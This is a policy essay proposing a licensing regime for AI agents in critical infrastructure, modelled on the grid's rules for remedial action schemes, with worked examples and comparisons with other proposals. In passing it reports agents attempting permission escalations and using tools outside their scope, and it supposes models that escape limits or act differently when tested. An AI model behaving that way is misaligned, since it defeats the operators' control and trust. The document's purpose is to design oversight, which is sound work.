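Al-Refai and colleagues argue that the differences between fields are smaller than they look. In their survey, they find the same gaps in power systems, vehicles, computing and communication networks, and they propose a common framework with graded certification, as in aviation. Different fields could share methods for logging, testing and limiting an agent's permissions, but each would still need its own models to judge whether a particular action is safe.

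They would also need someone like the reliability coordinator, who can see what is happening across companies and order them to act. The supplier of a widely used AI model might notice that its agents were all making the same mistake, but it would not see most of the physical results. It could switch the agents off, but it would have a commercial reason to keep them running and no authority over the companies using them. Outside the grid, this assumption holds for some well-defined tasks within one organisation, but rarely for a whole industry.

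### How far does the "Assured autonomy" argument go?

Dai and colleagues start from the premise that an AI system needs more structure around it as it gains freedom to act, which they call the autonomy paradox. Grid operators already work this way, with fixed limits, plans for specified failures, and load shedding as a last resort. Dai and colleagues would hold an AI system's recommendations to the same security limits and return control to simpler rules or a person when conditions leave the tested range.

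They would also choose the plan that performs best under the worst plausible conditions. Suppose plan A costs $10,000 on a normal day and $5 million on a stormy one, while plan B costs $15,000 on a normal day and $200,000 on a stormy one. If a storm comes one day in 1,000, A is slightly cheaper on average, at $14,990 a day against $15,185. But if the chance could be as high as one in 100, a cautious planner would choose B, because at that rate A would average $59,900 a day and B only $16,850.

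This approach works well when an agent's possible actions are hard to list, because the planner can use limits and worst cases instead. It can also deal with common-cause failures, but only if the planner knows which agents share a model and includes their joint failure among the plausible conditions; otherwise, the analysis will understate the risk.

Dai and colleagues also favour AI models that always give the same output for the same input, so that investigators can replay a decision. That would help after an accident, but an agent could still behave differently in a test than in a real emergency, because the two are different inputs. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee safety and can spread a wrong rule faster.

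The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no trial of an agent on a grid. The closest real test is probably the introduction of inverters, which brought new control software into an industry that already had explicit limits, shared models and the N-1 rule. Solar plants still disconnected together in ways the models had left out, and the rule meant to prevent this took ten years.

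## What would a licence for AI agents modelled on the grid's rules require?

The assumptions about failure behind the grid's rules hold only partly for AI agents, so a licence would have to borrow some of those rules, change others and add a few that grid operators have never needed. Each licence would let one company use one agent for one stated job, much as a reliability coordinator approves one remedial action scheme in one place.

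### What exactly gets the licence?

A regulator could approve four different things:

| What gets approval | Question | Nearest counterpart on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as its developer supplies it | Does it have dangerous abilities or habits wherever it runs? | None under NERC, whose standards bind owners and not manufacturers |
| The deployed agent: the model with its instructions, tools, permissions, data and job | Can it do this job here without endangering anything beyond it? | Approval of a remedial action scheme |
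| The organisation that uses it | Does it have the staff, tools and procedures to supervise an agent? | Certification of reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators |
| The supervising person | Can this person notice a mistake and stop the agent? | The system operator's certificate |

One utility might use a model to summarise outage reports while another uses the same model to open circuit breakers. Approving the model would cover both uses, although only the second could black out a town. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) therefore argues for approving the deployment, which it defines as the combination of the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human supervision, the shutdown controls and the intended use.

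That is what the main licence should cover. The organisation and the supervisor would have to be approved before it was granted. Which model an agent uses still matters, because agents that share a model may fail together.

### Eleven elements

| Element | Grid rule behind it | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | The owner of a remedial action scheme must seek approval, test it and repair it | Directly |
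| Operating envelope | The owner's file states the scheme's triggers and actions | With changes |
| Tier set by the worst effect | Limited-impact status | With changes |
| Review by a body without a stake | The reliability coordinator's review | Directly on the grid, but new elsewhere |
| Interaction tests | Checks against other schemes and protection | With changes |
| Staged authority | Separate approvals to energise, synchronise and operate a plant | With changes |
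| Certified person who can stop the agent | The system operator's certificate and authority | The certificate transfers, but a test of stopping is new |
| Re-approval after defined changes | The list of functional modifications | The principle transfers, but the list is new |
| Event analysis on a deadline | Analysis within 120 days | With changes |
| Periodic retests | Tests every six or twelve years | The principle transfers, but the intervals are new |
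| Public register | The coordinator's database of schemes | Public access is new |

### Who answers for the agent, and what may it do?

PRC-012-2, the standard for remedial action schemes, already deals with shared ownership. According to NERC, a company that owns a whole scheme is solely responsible for it, and if several companies own parts, each must take part in the owner's duties.

An AI agent may involve a model developer, a software firm that connects the model to tools, a cloud company and the utility. The licence should treat the utility as the owner, because the utility gives the agent permission to act and can revoke that permission. The utility would then have to use contracts to get what it needs from the others, such as advance notice of a new model.

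An owner could trace and limit an agent's actions with a system like the one a large cloud provider uses to control more than 20 AI agents that help run its network. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes this system. Each request carries the identities of both the agent and the person who delegated the task, and the agent gets only the permissions that both of them have. However, the person must be logged in, so an agent may be unable to deal with a fault at night.

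The same system sets operating limits in five layers. A rule can let an agent use a tool, but only some of its functions, only on certain equipment, only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices. Agents can read data from network devices but can change the devices only through a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested.

Over eight months the system ran playbooks 1,474 times and blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra permissions. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes. They also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, so it was essential to deny everything that the rules did not expressly allow. These figures are good evidence that the limits held, but much weaker evidence about whether the agents chose well, since running an approved playbook at the wrong moment would still count as authorised.

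Unlike the file for a remedial action scheme, an agent's file could not describe what the agent will do, only what it is able to do. The reviewer would therefore have to test the agent's permissions directly.

### How much could go wrong?

An AI agent could qualify for a lighter tier in the same way as a limited-impact scheme, but the reviewer would have to assume a worse failure. PRC-012-2 covers misfires that a single faulty component could cause. For an agent, the reviewer should assume that it takes the most harmful sequence of actions its permissions allow, and that other agents running the same model do so simultaneously.

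The tier could instead depend on how many dollars of damage, or how many deaths or serious injuries, an agent could cause. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft from the AI developer Anthropic that Politico obtained. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

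That threshold is for blocking models and may not suit a tier for agents, but it shows the difficulty. The cost of a blackout depends on how long it lasts, how cold the weather is and who loses power. Engineers can simulate whether a failure would stay inside a defined area more easily than they can estimate that cost. Outside the grid there is often no such area, and a limit on money may be the best substitute.

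### Review, trials and supervision

The grid's reliability coordinator could review agents as it reviews schemes, with AI specialists added to its panel. Most other industries would first have to create a reviewer.

Interactions between agents would be harder to test than those between schemes, because agents can respond to each other. With two schemes, a reviewer can compare the triggers to see whether the same lightning strike would set off both. With two agents, the reviewer would have to run both in one simulation, with realistic delays in their data. For example, one agent might raise the voltage in its area, a neighbour's agent might detect the rise and lower it, and the first might raise it again five minutes later. Each would be following sensible instructions, but together they would wear out the switches.

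An agent could gain authority in stages, as a new power plant does. It would first record what it would have done, then advise an operator, then control one small piece of equipment, and finally use its whole envelope. Each stage needs its own limit on how much the grid could lose, a precaution missing at Hornsea.

A power plant that passes its tests eventually gets full permission, but an agent in the system that Malik and colleagues describe never does. High-risk changes in that system need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start the approval process, however good its record. Granting full permission after testing is reasonable for a job with limited impact. The stricter rule is better for a job whose failure could cascade, because a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in an emergency.

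The licence would also name a certified person with the authority to stop the agent. NERC's certificate shows that the person understands the grid, but the authority to stop an agent is worth little if the agent acts too fast. If an operator needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, an agent that sends an order every ten seconds can send 12 more orders in that time. A reviewer could limit the agent to one order every two minutes, or check that the grid could tolerate any 12 orders it might send.

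Stopping the agent must also leave the equipment in a safe state. An agent halfway through moving load from one line to another might do more harm by stopping than by finishing. The owner would therefore have to show what takes over once it stops, and the supervisor would have to practise the handover. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points to recent international standards work on these issues, including whether people can observe an AI system and take control from it in time.

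### What happens after approval?

NERC's list of functional modifications needs the most rewriting for AI agents. It exempts a new relay that does only what the old one did, but nobody can confirm that about a new AI model. It also exempts changes to settings, but a sentence added to an agent's instructions can change its behaviour as much as new hardware would. The list for agents should therefore cover changes to an agent's model, permissions, data and approval steps, as Brager suggests for AI tools in general, and to its standing instructions.

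A four-month review of every model change would be too slow, and would delay fixes as well as faulty updates. If a separate program enforces the agent's operating envelope, the reviewer's worst-case study doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, so it remains valid when the model changes. A new model could then go into service after a fixed set of tests and a short review. Wider permissions would still need the full four-month review.

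The deadline for analysing events would also have to change. An owner has 120 days to analyse a scheme's operation, and an agent that acts every five minutes would make 34,560 decisions in that time. The owner could keep the 120 days for the full analysis but return the agent to an advisory role within hours.

NERC requires an analysis every time a scheme operates, which is practical because schemes rarely operate. An agent's owner could instead analyse every emergency action, every order that the checks blocked or an operator reversed, and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a failure to act leaves no order to investigate.

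*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. It recommends keeping evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity, strengthening containment before the agent resumes, and notifying the government. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though it may also apply to those that use them.

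It defines an incident as "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits. If an agent followed its instructions, stayed within its permissions and shut down the wrong power plant, that would not count as an incident. NERC's questions about a scheme would reveal the mistake, because they include whether the action solved the problem and whether it did any harm.

Retests every six years suit relays and wiring, but an agent might go through a dozen models in that time. An annual retest seems more sensible, though there is no evidence yet for a particular interval. Each retest should use new situations because a model might recognise the old ones.

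Finally, the licence would go on a register like the reliability coordinator's database of schemes. The entry for an agent should also give the model, its supplier and the amount of generation or demand the agent can disconnect. Someone could then add up how much all the agents running the same model can disconnect. The public could see most entries, but the exact limits would stay confidential to avoid helping an attacker.

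A register works only if a control system can tell which agent sent an order, and the technology for this is still developing. In August, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity. The standards institute NIST has been doing non-binding work on the problem. The law firm Pillsbury describes a NIST project on authenticating agents and controlling their permissions, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on the subject in October.

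### Two agents on the same form

A capacitor bank supplies reactive power and so raises the local voltage. The rise, as a share of normal voltage, is roughly

rise ≈ Q / S

where Q is the size of the bank and S is the network's short-circuit strength at that point, a measure of how firmly it holds its voltage. With Q = 30 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and S = 2,000 MVA, switching on one bank raises the voltage by 1.5 percent of normal.

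Suppose a transmission company wants an agent to switch four such banks in one 138 kV area, where the voltage must stay between 95 and 105 percent of normal. At night, the voltage is 101 percent with all the banks off and would rise to 107 percent with all four on. At the afternoon peak, it is 93 percent with the banks off and 99 percent with all four on.

The company could limit the agent to two banks at night, which would hold the voltage to 104 percent. At least two banks must be on at the peak, but the agent could leave them all off. A simple relay at each bank could switch that bank on if the voltage stayed below 95 percent. If the relays had different time delays, two of them would act and bring the voltage to 96 percent.

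The reviewer would repeat the study with a line out of service. This would weaken the network, so switching each bank would change the voltage more. If even the worst switching sequence caused no harm outside the area, the agent could have limited-impact status.

Now suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to buy parts. It can spend up to $50,000 on each order and $1 million a day.

| Part of the form | Capacitor agent | Purchasing agent |
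|---|---|---|
| Owner | The transmission company | The manufacturer |
| Envelope | Four named banks, with at most two on at night | Approved suppliers and parts, $50,000 an order, $1 million a day |
| Worst misfire | 104 percent voltage at night | $1 million a day of unwanted parts until someone notices |
| Worst failure to act | 93 percent voltage until the relays restore 96 percent | The factory runs out of a part and stops |
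| Reviewer | The reliability coordinator | No obvious body |
| Interaction test | A simulation with neighbouring controls | A simulation of the company's own stock and orders |
| Stages | Record, advise, switch one bank, switch four | Record, advise, spend $1,000 an order, spend $50,000 |
| Person who can stop it | A certified system operator | A purchasing manager, with no required certificate |
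| Changes that need re-approval | Model, instructions, data or banks | Model, instructions, data, suppliers or spending limits |
| Event analysis | Voltage records show whether each switch helped | Invoices show what it bought, but not always whether it should have |
| Retest | Simulated emergencies with known answers | Invented orders, some with no agreed answer |
| Register | An addition to the coordinator's database | A new one |

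The form works fairly well for the manufacturer's own losses. If the payment system enforces the daily limit and managers take five days to notice a mistake, the company loses at most $5 million, plus the cost of any stoppage. But the purchasing agent has no equivalent of the simulation that shows whether the capacitor agent's mistakes would stay inside the 138 kV area.

Suppose 200 manufacturers use agents running the same model, and all of the agents read the same report of a coming shortage. If each spends its full daily limit on the scarce part, they order $200 million worth in a day and cause the shortage they were trying to avoid, even though every agent has obeyed its licence. A register would let a regulator calculate the $200 million, but no accepted program calculates how much the market could absorb, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent of the grid's 105 percent voltage limit.

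The mistakes are also harder to reverse. An operator can switch off a capacitor bank in seconds, but a signed order may bind the company. A right to cancel within a day would help, and so would a lower daily limit for scarce parts. Both precautions are rough, and nobody can check them against a model of the market.

A licence for the purchasing agent could therefore certify that its owner's losses are capped, but not that its effects stay local. Most purchasing agents probably don't need a licence, because the company that chooses the agent bears most of the loss and can set the limits itself. The case for public rules is stronger for scarce goods that many companies buy at once.

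The comparison also shows a gap in the grid's own rules. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes the remote switching of voltage equipment that an operator would otherwise switch by hand. The capacitor agent might therefore need no individual approval today, although it is the easier of the two to test.

### Autonomy, scores or oversight?

Other proposals for licensing agents measure different things. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, would limit how independently an agent works. They define five levels by the role of the user, which may be a person or another agent:

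| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone, and the user can only watch or shut it off |

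An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work, given its model, tools, instructions and surroundings. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Any change to the agent's specifications or surroundings would require renewal, which could be faster for minor changes.

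The test of autonomy would measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. This is a good way to find out whether an agent depends on its user, but it doesn't measure what happens when the agent is wrong.

Autonomy is also a poor guide to danger on the grid. A protective relay works with almost no human involvement, yet it is safe enough because it can disconnect only one piece of equipment. An agent that asks before every action could black out a city if its operator approved a bad plan. Feng and colleagues partly recognise this problem by separating autonomy from "agency", which depends on the tools an agent can use. Grid rules mostly limit agency. An autonomy certificate could not replace an operating envelope,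 but it would be a useful addition because it would show the reviewer how much the safety case relies on a person.

Saparning's proposal comes closer to a licence to operate. It would give each deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (whether the system follows human goals and rules), effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The basic rule is

approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

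where τ is the threshold for that use and jurisdiction. Suppose the threshold is 70 and an agent scores 90, 85, 88, 60 and 92. Its average is 83, but the proposal would refuse it a licence because its control score is only 60. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold, so a control score of 73 with an interval from 66 to 80 would fail too.

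The minimum rule is sensible, because accurate forecasts don't make up for a broken stop button. The scores are the weak point. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so the formula works only if a high risk score means low risk. More importantly, he describes the scores in words and doesn't give calculations that two reviewers could repeat and agree on. A control score of 73 has no physical meaning, unlike the 104 percent voltage that the capacitor agent's reviewer can calculate.

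The proposal would also store a digital fingerprint of each piece of evidence, so that anyone could detect later changes. Saparning says this would expose fake audits, but an audit that was false from the start would still have a valid fingerprint. The grid has a stronger protection because planners can run the simulation again.

Sharma and Pursiainen would match human oversight to the task. An automatic system would act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing load within milliseconds. During steady operation, a person would watch and could take over. When restoring service after a failure, the system would need a person's approval before each important action. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits.

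Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme suits control rooms because it lets an agent's freedom shrink as conditions worsen. The capacitor agent might act under supervision on a normal day but need approval for each switch once two lines were out. Like NERC, they consider both failures to act and wrong actions. But they propose no licensing body and no test of which mode is safe. A licence could supply such a test by including the trigger for each change of mode in the envelope.

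The proposals also differ on who would issue the approval. Feng and colleagues would accept a government agency, a non-profit or a company. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems, and describes control of certification as a source of profit and a "strategic moat". A reliability coordinator, by contrast, is supposed to have no stake in whether a scheme goes ahead. Insurance could work well for the purchasing agent, whose mistakes cost its owner money. It would work less well for blackouts, because many people who lose power may have no claim against the utility.

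### Rules for the developer

Proposals in Congress and from AI companies mostly concern the developer. Three House members released a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five elements for a law on the most capable models: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of progress.

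*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules under which a developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block the model's training, internal use or release. The developer might also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

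None of these steps would determine whether the capacitor agent may switch four banks, because a model could pass every test for biological weapons and still misread a voltage. An agent licence would do little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only for its own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) warns that the most advanced systems will be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that make them.

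Rules for developers would still help whoever reviews an agent. A utility can test how an agent handles low voltage, but it can't easily find out whether the underlying model tries to escape its limits or behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer's own evaluators are better placed to check this. The grid has no such inspection of manufacturers, which might have helped with the inverter code that caused problems at Odessa.

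Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Stanton expects more interest in regulation when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but quotes a professor who predicts that the Trump administration would veto such regulation.

### What would it cost, and who would escape it?

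A careful review is expensive. If five specialists each spent 80 hours reviewing the capacitor agent at $150 an hour, the review would cost $60,000, which may be more than the agent saves in a year. If the company wanted the same agent in 20 areas, separate reviews would cost $1.2 million.

Both the lighter tier and approving agents as a class would reduce this cost. After one full review, each further area might need only a 40-hour study of its local voltage, for a total of $174,000. Reliability coordinators review remedial action schemes individually because each is unique, so class approval would be new. It would be safe only if the reviewer also considered what would happen if all 20 agents failed together.

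Delay could be a bigger burden than the fees. If a supplier released a new model every three months and each review took four months, the company would never be up to date. Short reviews within a fixed envelope would solve most of this problem. Local decisions may also be faster. At the cloud provider, the median time for a change to access rules fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 when the teams responsible for each tool began setting the rules themselves. But those teams were approving access to their own tools, so a licensing body would have to give up some independence to match their speed. That would be reasonable for changes that narrow an agent's permissions or make small repairs, but not for changes that widen its permissions.

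Licensing can also protect established companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. Licensing the deployed agent reduces this advantage, because a small developer's model can qualify for a narrow job without passing every test that a general model might face. Publishing the test methods and barring the reviewer from making a profit on certificates would also help.

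Licensing could push utilities towards the same model and make common-cause failure worse, because they would prefer a model that had already passed 30 reviews to one that had passed none. A regulator could limit the total power that one model controls to the largest sudden loss the region prepares for. In Texas that is 2,750 MW, enough for 27 agents that can each disconnect 100 MW. The 28th utility would have to choose another model, even if that model was slightly less capable.

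Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If agents needed a licence only when they controlled 75 MW or more, a company could divide 300 MW among five agents with 60 MW each. The regulator should therefore add together the megawatts controlled by agents that share an owner, a model or a supplier, as NERC adds together the capacity of a wind farm's turbines. The data-centre standards show how easily a rule about individual sites can miss the risk of many sites failing at once.

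A company could also call its agent advisory and have an operator click "approve". Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that acts alone. The regulator could look at what operators do in practice. If they approve 143 of an agent's 144 recommendations in a shift, each within ten seconds, the regulator should license the agent as one that acts alone.

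If the licence applied only to products that companies sell, a company could also avoid it by building an agent for internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually be read more broadly than public or commercial release. It would be safer to remove any doubt about whether internal agents are covered by attaching the licence to the permission to act. The grid's rule already works this way, since a utility needs approval for a remedial action scheme it builds for itself.

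Some companies may not apply for a licence. On the grid, control software could reject orders from any agent without a valid entry in the register, because orders to major equipment pass through a limited number of control systems. Unlicensed agents that make purchases would be harder to block, because purchases pass through thousands of websites, banks and email accounts, and a seller may not know that the buyer is an agent.
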